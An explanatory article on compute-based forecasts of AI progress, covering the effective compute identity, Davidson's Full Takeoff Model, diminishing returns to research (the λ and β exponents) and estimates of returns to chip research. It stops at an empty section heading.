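# Diminishing returns and fab construction delays in forecasts of chip and algorithm progress

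## What do these forecasts try to predict, and from what?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most paid mental work, and how quickly they will pass through the levels below it. Some of these forecasts start from computation. Developers train AI systems by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and systems trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. Forecasters therefore estimate how much computation a given ability needs, how much the largest developers can afford now, and how quickly that gap is closing. The speed depends on money, on how quickly research improves the chips and training methods, and on how quickly factories can make the chips.

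### Chips, fabs and training runs

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of transistors, the switches that do its arithmetic. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips that AI developers use, and other companies, above all TSMC of Taiwan, manufacture them on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Manufacturing improves in steps called process generations. Each generation is a set of machines and methods that fits more transistors into the same area than the one before. Generations have names like "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", which no longer match the size of any part. A better design can improve performance within an existing process generation, but a new generation needs new equipment and often a new fab, as does a large increase in the number of chips.

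A training run produces an AI model, which is a long list of numbers. The training software adjusts those numbers repeatedly so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which forecasters count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. They call the total for a run its training compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 look back at AI forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, puts the growth in training compute for the most advanced language models at fivefold a year in *Trends in AI* (2026).

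Forecasters use two measures to estimate how much training a budget will buy. One is FLOP per dollar, the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys. Forecasters usually track it by dividing a chip's top speed by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, divides the theoretical peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic by the inflation-adjusted purchase price. It leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Developers mostly train with less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows. To convert speed into a total number of operations, a forecaster also has to assume a working life for the chip, often two years. This assumption doesn't affect the growth rate as long as it stays fixed.

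The other measure is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance than in some base year. If one operation with 2025 methods achieves what ten achieved with 2020 methods, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that better data can contribute to this rise, as well as better algorithms.

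### The effective compute identity

Multiplying these measures by the size of the budget gives effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives physical FLOP, and the last term converts those into the number of FLOP that would have done the same job with base-year methods. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and roughly $10 million to train, according to the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. That comes to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A developer who spent ten times as much, on chips with twice the FLOP per dollar, using methods three times as efficient, would have sixty times the effective compute. Other forecasts also combine investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress.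 Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does so, but compares the result with a different estimate of how much computation is enough.

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a growth rate is just the slope of a logarithm over time. Writing g for the growth rate:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

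In Davidson's example, a fairly weak AI system would take 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can, would take 10^36. Effective compute then has to grow a millionfold between the two. If spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, the rates sum to 110%. The waiting time t solves e^(1.1t) = 1,000,000, so t is 13.8 divided by 1.1, or 12.6 years, which he rounds to 13.

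The percentages in that example are continuous growth rates, and reading them as ordinary annual rates gives a different answer. A quantity with a continuous rate g grows by a factor of e^(gt) over t years. At 40% it is 49% larger after one year, because the growth compounds throughout the year, and at 110% it triples. Davidson uses continuous rates because they add exactly. Ordinary annual increases have to be multiplied instead, so rises of 30%, 40% and 40% give 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or 2.55, which is an increase of 155%. A millionfold rise at that pace would take nearly 15 years. The two conventions hardly differ below about 10%, but most rates in this field are well above that. Dividing 0.69 by a continuous rate gives the doubling time in years, so 28% means doubling every two and a half years.

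The identity is true by definition, but the forecast built on it also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that all later research only reduces that amount. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists what this leaves out, including training data as a separate input and any jumps in ability as effective compute grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to an earlier forecast of this type because he expected a new paradigm to upset the calculation in a way that no efficiency multiplier could capture. Astral Codex Ten found no such shift by early 2026. The nearest candidate was the practice, from about 2024, of letting models reason for longer before they answer, which changed one trend line but not the general picture. These six years give the assumption decent support, but they can't settle whether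 it will hold all the way to AGI.

### Two ways to project the terms

The simplest way to project the three terms is to extend their past trends. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report known as Bio Anchors. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.) Cotra estimated how much training compute would be needed from biological quantities (the anchors), such as the computation that a human brain performs, and projected the supply of compute from trends. As Davidson restates her best guesses, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency every two to three, each up to some maximum. Spending on the largest training run also doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows at 3% a year. Each term therefore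 starts out growing at about 28% a year, for a total of 84%, and the total drops to 59% once spending reaches 1% of GDP. A ten-thousandfold increase takes 11 years at the 84% rate and about 15 at the 59% rate.

The accuracy of a trend forecast depends on which trend the forecaster picks. For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained a series of image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years, reasoning that researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark and that progress towards a general system would be slower, but it turned out to be faster. Astral Codex Ten judges that the forecasts of this period were close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but assumed algorithms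 would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was around 200%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, which range from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. An improvement of 200% a year is a tripling, or a continuous rate of 110%, so algorithms alone were improving as fast as all three terms combined in Davidson's example. With training compute also growing fivefold a year, the millionfold increase would take about five years instead of 13.

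Forecasters can instead model what produced the trend. FLOP per dollar rose because companies paid engineers and scientists to raise it, so Davidson estimates how much improvement a given amount of research has produced, guesses how much research there will be, and calculates future improvement from the two. He reports in his summary that FLOP per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is all the research spending on chips to date. When that total grows at 5% a year, FLOP per dollar grows at about 25%. If the total grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 85%, and its doubling time would fall from nearly three years to less than one.

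A trend line and an input-based forecast give much the same answer while research keeps growing at its old pace. If research budgets suddenly double or slump, only the input-based forecast changes. This is a large advantage in forecasting AI, since forecasters expect spending to change a great deal. But an input-based forecast requires more guesses, above all about how fast research spending will grow in circumstances that have never occurred before. Davidson calls his own numbers for this period of rising investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

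The second method shares the weaknesses of the first, because it also depends on measuring past progress to work out what past research achieved. In most measurements available to Davidson, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years for the training of AGI, and called the choice conservative. Her underestimate therefore carried over into his model, even though the two models work quite differently.

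### The Full Takeoff Model

That machinery is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in 2023 and which is the running example from here on. Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers can enter their own numbers. Davidson built the model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The user supplies the training compute that AGI would need with 2020 algorithms (Davidson's central guess is 10^36 FLOP), the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation (a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from ten to a hundred million plausible), the growth of investment, the returns to research, and how much the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest. At each time step, the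 program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, how many tasks AI can perform. It then adds that AI labour to the human effort going into chips, algorithms and the wider economy. The output is a year-by-year path for spending, FLOP per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and world output. In the summary, the median year for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors, and the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years. In the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the medians are 2045 and 3.6 years. All these dates are now outdated, because progress over the following three years was much faster than they assumed. The model's structure is still worth studying because later modellers have had to deal with the same two complications.

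Research has diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles a year's progress, and each further improvement tends to take more work than the last. A tenfold increase in research budgets would therefore speed up progress by much less than tenfold. How much less depends on a few numbers that economists estimate from decades of data on chips and from a much shorter and noisier record on algorithms.

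The other is waiting for factories, which first affects the spending term. Davidson splits spending on the largest training run into the world's total spending on computation and the share that goes to that run. A determined developer can quickly raise its share by buying chips that would have gone elsewhere, but only to around 10% of the world's computation, by his estimate. Beyond that, bigger runs need more chips or better ones. Bidding up the price of existing chips adds no computation, so Davidson treats growth in world spending as growth in the number of chips, which depends on fabs that take years to build. Better chips can also have to wait for fabs, when a new design needs a process generation that no fab is yet equipped to produce.

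## Why does doubling the researchers not double the progress?

Forecasters who start from people and money need a formula that turns research into progress. Davidson's model and several later ones use a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies. Other economists have since applied it to single technologies, including computer hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

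growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of a technology, for example FLOP per dollar or algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is a continuous rate, as in the effective compute identity. I is research input, the year's research effort. θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of research into units of progress. The two exponents represent the diminishing returns. λ (lambda), the parallelisation exponent, applies to the amount of research going on at once, and β (beta), the difficulty exponent, applies to how far the technology has already advanced.

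### Crowding and difficulty

Suppose a field doubles its research staff overnight. The technology is still the same, so only the I^λ part of the formula changes. If λ is 1, progress that year doubles. If λ is 0.7, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. With the same λ, ten times the staff makes progress about 5 times as fast, so each researcher contributes half as much as before. Some newcomers repeat work that colleagues elsewhere are already doing. Others have to wait, because many research steps can't start until an earlier one has finished. Economists call this crowding "stepping on toes".

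If β is 0.8, the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve falls to 57% of its old value each time the technology level, A, doubles. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. They also have more to learn before they can add anything new, which economists call the burden of knowledge. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* reports evidence that this burden is growing in AI research. β could also be negative, in which case each discovery would make the next one easier and progress would speed up even with a fixed staff.

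A field can avoid crowding by spreading the same research over more years, but the research would be just as hard, because its difficulty depends only on how much progress the field has already made.

### Adding up past research

The law of motion gives a growth rate, and a forecast needs a level. To get from one to the other, write the growth rate as (1/A) × dA/dt and multiply both sides by A^β. That puts everything about the technology on the left and everything about research on the right:

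A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Integrating both sides from a starting date to a later date t gives:

A(t)^β = A(start)^β + βθ × (the sum of I^λ over the time between)

If λ is 1, the sum is cumulative research input. Once the technology has improved a lot, its starting level hardly matters, and A is proportional to cumulative research input raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative input then produces 1/β doublings of A. Davidson's figure of about five for chips therefore corresponds to a β of about 0.2.

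If λ is below 1, the total research input depends on how the work is spread over time, because each year's input is raised to the power λ before it is added. A hundred researchers working for ten years put in as many researcher-years as a thousand working for one, but with λ at 0.7, the ten-year programme adds twice as much to the total.

In the same equation, doubling A means multiplying A^β by 2^β, so the amount researchers have to add to A^β is 2^β times as large for each doubling as for the one before. When λ is 1, β is 1/r, where r is the returns to research. If r is 5.2, close to Davidson's figure for chips, each doubling takes 1.14 times the effort of the last. If r is 1.25, his figure for algorithms, it takes 1.74 times the effort. A fixed team that took two years over one doubling would need 2.3 years for the next and 2.6 for the one after if r is 5.2, but 3.5 and 6.1 years if r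 is 1.25. After ten doublings, the next one takes 3.8 times the effort of the first if r is 5.2, and 256 times if r is 1.25.

### Steady growth, and Romer's model

For A to grow at a constant rate, the product A^(−β) × I^λ has to stay constant. Research input must therefore rise fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty. Taking logarithms and then growth rates gives β × g(A) = λ × g(I), or:

g(A) = r × g(I), where r = λ/β

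If r is 1.25 and research input grows at 10% a year, the technology grows at 12.5% a year. If research input stops growing, the technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. To keep each doubling of the technology as quick as the last, a field has to multiply its staff by 2^(1/r) every time, whatever the separate values of λ and β. The multiplier is 1.14 for an r of 5.2 and 1.74 for an r of 1.25.

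Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. They are "endogenous" because research inside the model drives progress. They are only "semi" endogenous because steady progress requires research input to keep growing, and in Jones's model that growth comes from outside. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy classifies the Full Takeoff Model as semi-endogenous. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, models both hardware and software research this way.

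Paul Romer's 1990 model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers don't crowd each other and progress doesn't get harder. The growth rate is then θ × I. A research staff of constant size produces exponential growth at a constant rate forever, and doubling the staff permanently doubles that rate.

Romer's version doesn't fit the record well. Erdil and colleagues calculate that US research input grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, which multiplies it more than twentyfold. Total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and equipment can't account for, grew by only 1.41% a year on average. In Romer's model, productivity growth should have become more than twenty times faster over that period, but no such acceleration occurred. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the number of researchers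 multiplied by their research productivity, and find that the number of researchers has risen while their productivity has fallen sharply. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* makes an analogy to fuel. If fuel use rises twentyfold and speed still increases at the same rate, acceleration can't be proportional to fuel. To account for the difference, β has to be around 3 instead of Romer's 0.

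The same record could also be explained by λ and β both being 0, in which case the growth rate is θ however much research is done. Plain trend lines, such as Cotra's projections of chip and algorithm progress, make this assumption. Erdil and colleagues tested it against the US data and couldn't reject it (the p-value was 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They conclude that the figures alone give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. For chips, there are such reasons, since transistors don't shrink without engineers, so the doubt is about how precisely anyone can measure the effect.

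### How money becomes research input

Forecasters usually have figures for research spending, which is an imperfect guide to research effort. When employers compete for the same few specialists, part of a larger budget goes to higher salaries for people who were already doing the work. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. They had no direct series of those wages for the US economy, so they used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

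Dividing by wages corrects for the price of researchers but not for their quality. Erdil and colleagues point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argued in 2023 that the last researcher a field hires may be less productive than the average one. This is likely in a boom, when employers have to look beyond those best suited to the work.

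If a field with 100 researchers doubles its budget and salaries rise by 25%, the new budget pays for 160 people. If the 60 newcomers are each half as productive as the existing staff, research input rises from 100 to 130. With λ at 0.7, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.3^0.7, or about 1.2. Crowding accounts for the smallest part of the shortfall from doubled progress, after higher salaries and less productive newcomers. A forecaster who estimates λ from raw spending will include the salary and quality losses in it, and will count them twice if the model also adjusts for wages.

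Researchers also need equipment, which in AI is mainly chips for running experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat research input as the product of labour and experimental computation, each raised to the power 0.5. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then raises research input by a factor of only 1.41. They raise this input to a further power, λ, which they set at 0.6, and this reduces the gain to a factor of 1.23. In this model, most of the loss comes from the shortage of chips, and a developer could avoid much of it by buying more chips when it hires more researchers.

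The estimated returns also depend on whose research the forecaster counts. A forecaster studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing input lowers the estimated returns. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the price of light, for which they had a good long record. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower that price, and they gave up because they couldn't construct a series that covered all the relevant research.

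### Why r is easier to measure than lambda

In steady growth, dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research input gives r, but not λ or β separately. If both have grown at 20% a year for a long time, r is 1, and the record fits equally well whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. If they are both 1, researchers don't get in each other's way but discoveries quickly become harder, while if they are both 0.5, there is a lot of crowding but difficulty rises more slowly.

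The two cases differ when research input jumps. Suppose the number of researchers in this field suddenly rises tenfold, then keeps growing at 20% a year. In both cases, the technology eventually gets about ten times ahead of its old path. After five years, though, it is 6.7 times ahead if both exponents are 1, but only 3.4 times if both are 0.5. A forecaster who expects AI investment to surge therefore needs to know λ as well as r, and data from a long period of smooth growth doesn't help estimate λ.

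The US productivity data come close to this worst case. Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between the logarithms of research input and productivity, which makes 67 yearly figures about as useful for separating the exponents as three independent ones. Their best fit gives a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is consistent with almost any value a forecaster might use. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of 3.1 for β doesn't separate the exponents either, because they assumed a λ of 1 to get it.

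### What evidence there is on lambda

Economists have estimated λ many times with data on patents, research staff and spending. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined these estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of published results that shows which features of the studies go with higher or lower estimates. The average was about 0.2. At that value, doubling the research input produces only 15% more progress in a year, and ten times the input produces less than twice the progress. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour and in those that used instrumental variables, a technique meant to separate cause from correlation. Sequeira and Neves also found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish certain results more readily than others.

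An earlier meta-analysis by the same two economists found that difficulty rises only weakly as knowledge accumulates. Strong crowding with a weak rise in difficulty is nearly the reverse of what Bloom and colleagues assumed and found. Both combinations may still imply similar values of r, so they could predict the same steady growth but different effects from a surge. A forecaster of chips or AI shouldn't rely too heavily on the 0.2, because most of this literature concerns broad measures of knowledge rather than a single technology. The different results for labour and other measures also suggest that some of the apparent crowding comes from how economists count research.

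Erdil and colleagues got a clearer result from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured progress by how much less computing newer versions need to play at the same strength, and research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes. This input rose and fell more independently of progress than US research did, so they could estimate the exponents separately. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48. The data also favoured a real effect of research over none (p = 0.004). Still, Stockfish is a single program, and the study counted tests rather than people. Developers may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case the link between testing and progress runs partly the other way.

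For other kinds of software, there is too little data to say much. In computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the rate of progress from 2012 to 2022 and a count of the people who had published in the field. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about λ, with a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7, and the data narrowed it to between 0.3 and 6.

There may also be no fixed exponent that is right. When λ is 0.7, a millionfold increase in research input makes progress about 16,000 times faster, and a larger increase makes it faster still. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues instead for a ceiling on the speedup. In its example, engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Extra staff can't eliminate the time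 these rounds take, but an accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once. Epoch AI therefore proposes "parallelization technology" as a separate input, so that whichever is scarcer, this technology or research effort, limits progress. Better tools can raise the ceiling later. The historical estimates may not show whether a power law or a ceiling is right, because they come from modest increases in staff, where the two could look much alike even if they differ enormously for very large increases.

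### The argument over Davidson's 0.7

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets λ to 0.7 by default. The model's website labels this exponent a parallelisation penalty, which is easy to misread because a lower exponent means a larger penalty, and an exponent of 1 means no penalty.

Trent Kannegieter, in a long review of Davidson's report, argued for a much larger penalty. The notes on the website cite a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Kannegieter pointed out that Besiroglu's own estimates run from 0.02 to 0.13, and that the study mentions the meta-regression's figure of 0.2 only as a contrast. Kannegieter then ran the model with λ at 0.1 and everything else at its default, and full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. (These dates come from single runs with each input at Davidson's best guess, so they differ from the medians he reports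 for thousands of runs with varied inputs.)

The values in this argument imply very different gains from hiring:

| λ | Source of the value | Speed of progress with twice the research input | With ten times the research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumption by Bloom and colleagues | 2.00 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | Davidson's default | 1.62 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 1.52 times | 4.0 times |
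| 0.39 | Erdil and colleagues, for Stockfish | 1.31 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | Kannegieter's test | 1.07 times | 1.3 times |

Kannegieter also gave reasons to expect unusually wasteful research in AI. Investors with little technical knowledge would fund hopeless projects, rival companies would pursue the same inventions in secret, and the United States and China would duplicate each other's work. One critic replied that most research fields have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors, so the historical record already reflects these problems. Kannegieter largely accepted this but maintained the point about investors, because a boom attracts more people who can't judge what they are funding. The critic agreed that AI would probably have a worse problem with investors, but doubted that this would change the forecast much. Bad investment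 reduces the amount of research input that money buys, and it lowers the estimated λ only if the wasted share grows with spending, as it probably would in a boom.

Critics also questioned the five-year delay. One found that the same change in λ added two years on the model's aggressive settings and three on the settings the critic preferred. Kannegieter agreed that the size of the delay depends on the settings, and explained that the aggressive ones reach full automation by 2027 anyway, which leaves less time for slower research to add up. One reason such a drastic cut in λ moves the date by only a few years on any settings is that λ affects only research. Developers can still increase effective compute by spending more on training runs, and the exponent doesn't apply to that spending.

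The result also depends on whether β changes with λ. Reducing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 while holding β fixed cuts r to a seventh, and the model then no longer matches the past growth that r is supposed to summarise. Davidson and Houlden avoid this in their simulations by drawing r and the strength of crowding separately, so that β adjusts when crowding changes. A lower λ then mostly slows the response to a surge in research and has less effect on long-run progress.

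The critics' main objection was that making researchers faster is different from adding more of them. If AI tools let every researcher work twice as fast, the field doesn't get more crowded. The integrated law of motion supports this objection. A staff working at double speed for a year does what it would otherwise have done in two, so it adds twice as much to the sum, while a staff of twice the size adds only 2^λ times as much. Davidson and Houlden apply this distinction to AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 equally able ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that the larger number speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Both factors would be much higher if the supply of chips for experiments grew too.

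Another critic argued that AI systems could share what they learn almost instantly and completely, so a large group would act more like one very capable researcher than a crowd. That would avoid much of the duplicated work that occurs among human teams. But identical copies of one system would share its blind spots and might all overlook the same idea. Sharing knowledge also doesn't remove the wait when one experiment depends on the result of another, so the effect on λ depends on how much of AI research consists of separate problems that many workers can attack at once.

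These objections do little to support a value of 0.7 for human researchers, who do most of the work in the early years of the model's forecast. Most published estimates point to a lower value for that period, though none is reliable enough to fix it at 0.1 or 0.2. Davidson has since moved to a slightly larger penalty. In 2025 he and Houlden lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.6, adding that they were "not aware of good evidence" about its value.

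## How quickly have returns to chip research diminished?

Data on chip research go back to the early 1970s and cover a more than millionfold improvement, so r is easier to estimate for chips than for any kind of software. Most forecasters start from the work of Bloom and colleagues, who used chips as a leading example of research becoming less productive.

### How much research Moore's law takes

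Bloom and colleagues measured progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. They treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, since any recent slowdown would strengthen their finding.

To measure research input, they collected the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving these out would have made early research look too small and its growth too fast. Intel, for example, accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other products, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of it concerned chips. They then divided each year's total by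 graduate earnings, as they had for the whole economy, to convert it into a number of researchers.

Keeping transistor density growing at the same rate, in line with Moore's law, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

The same figures imply a high r, despite the steep fall in research productivity. Research input rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while density grew by 35% a year, so r is 35% divided by 6.7%, or 5.2. The difficulty exponent is only about 0.2, compared with 3.7 to 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat in the same study. When a technology grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research input rises, whatever r is. It fell quickly in chips because companies expanded their research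 quickly, and they did so because demand for better chips made it worthwhile. If they had expanded it by only 2% a year, an r of 5.2 implies that density would have grown by about 10% a year and research productivity would have fallen by only 2% a year.

This result doesn't depend on how much researchers crowd each other. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with λ at 0.75 and found that productivity fell more slowly, by 5.1% a year. β shrinks in the same proportion, so r doesn't change.

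### From density to FLOP per dollar

Davidson needed r for FLOP per dollar. He took one of Bloom and colleagues' series for research spending, extended it beyond 2015, adjusted it for inflation instead of wages, and worked out how fast the cumulative total had grown. For progress, he read off FLOP per dollar in 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an appendix to Cotra's draft report. He also used data on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which developers do most AI training. Each estimate of r is one growth rate divided by the other:

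| Years covered | Estimated r | Yearly growth of FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970 to 2018 (whole period) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006 to 2022 (GPUs only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the GPU figure of 5.2 as his median estimate of current returns. He thought the true value could be higher if returns recovered towards their long-run level, or lower if they had worsened since 2008–2018. If cumulative research grows at 5% a year, FLOP per dollar doubles every two years with an r of 7.1 but every 3.2 years with an r of 4.3.

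His value matches the 5.2 implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures, but this is partly a coincidence. They measured transistors and yearly research, while he measured FLOP per dollar and cumulative research. His method gives 6.7 over almost the same period as theirs.

The drop after 2008 is harder to explain. Chip companies' research budgets once grew by about 10% a year, but by the 2010s they grew by about 4%, so cumulative research also grew more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, FLOP per dollar would have grown by 38% a year after 2008, but it grew by 23%. The slower growth of research therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the slowdown. The rest could reflect worse returns or errors in the data, since the estimate for that decade depends on the values for just two years. If the 2018 figure were too low by a third, r for the decade would be about 5.0 instead of 4.3.

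One reason for worse returns is physical. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so engineers could put more of them on a chip without making it hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, then broke down, and clock speeds stalled. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) traced the effects by matching benchmark scores for ordinary processors with their release prices. The time to finish a single task began improving more slowly around 2005, but throughput, the amount of work a chip can do when running many tasks at once, kept improving at the old pace until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing didn't start falling more slowly until the mid-2010s. AI training splits easily into many simultaneous calculations, so stalled clock speeds affected it less than most software, which is a good reason to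 prefer the GPU figure to the 4.3.

FLOP per dollar is the right measure for effective compute, but it also depends on the seller's profit margin, which has little to do with research. In Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margins, FLOP per dollar would jump without any new research. Margins don't affect transistor density, but density alone doesn't determine how much training compute a dollar buys.

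### Whose research counts

Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting chip research. Their baseline includes everything that specialised chip companies spend. Their narrow count includes only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest is about semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Dividing 35% by the growth of each count gives a wide range for r:

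| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Broad count, with half weight for conglomerates and newer specialist firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow count | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least credible. Intel was tiny in 1971, so its research grew very fast, while much of the progress in its chips came from work done elsewhere.

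A count limited to AI chip design would have the same flaw. Nvidia's research spending grew by 14% a year after inflation from 2005 to 2021. Compared with 28% growth in GPU price-performance, that implies an r of about 2. But Nvidia's chips also improved because TSMC developed better manufacturing processes and companies such as ASML built better equipment, and the count excludes their research.

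A forecaster could also count research beyond semiconductors. Davidson's model starts from about $80 billion of semiconductor research in 2022, while he estimates that research in the whole computing and electronics industry came to around $400 billion. Chips also depend on advances in materials science, much of which happens outside the industry. Bloom and colleagues point out that these outside advances make chip research look more productive, so their figures, if anything, understate how quickly it became harder. Forecasters therefore have reason to suspect that r is too high, because outside advances wouldn't speed up to match if chip budgets surged while the rest of science carried on as before.

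Davidson thinks the narrow count matters more in the next few years, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the wide count over decades, when progress may need entirely new kinds of computing. His own count lies in between, so he expects the model to underestimate chip progress at first and overestimate it later.

The most detailed critique of the original study is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, published in 2021 by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They objected that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues defined ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage growth. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times more transistors per year in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues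 agree that ideas have no natural unit. The objection doesn't affect r, though, since estimating r requires only the growth rates of density and research. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

Their other main objection concerns the count of researchers. They showed how four assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold rise:

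- Counting only semiconductor research, as in the narrow count, reduces it to 8-fold.
- If half of that research was about products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the best engineers left for software and the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas as before, there was no rise at all.
- If ageing, bureaucratic companies made it twice as hard to produce ideas and put them to use, the effective number of researchers halved.

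Guzey and colleagues called this a hypothetical exercise and thought it implausible that the research needed per doubling had stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone believed that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

The dispute was about whether research had become harder, but each of these corrections also raises r. If research input rose 4-fold, it grew by only 3.2% a year and r is nearly 11. If Guzey and colleagues are right, extra chip research would produce far more progress than Davidson assumes.

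The corrections for irrelevant research are reasonable, and the series Davidson used already includes the first of them. The other two corrections don't belong in a model driven by budgets. If an expanding industry has to hire less able people and run larger bureaucracies, the same will probably be true of future expansions, so removing these effects from the historical record would exaggerate what more money can buy.

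### Research or production experience?

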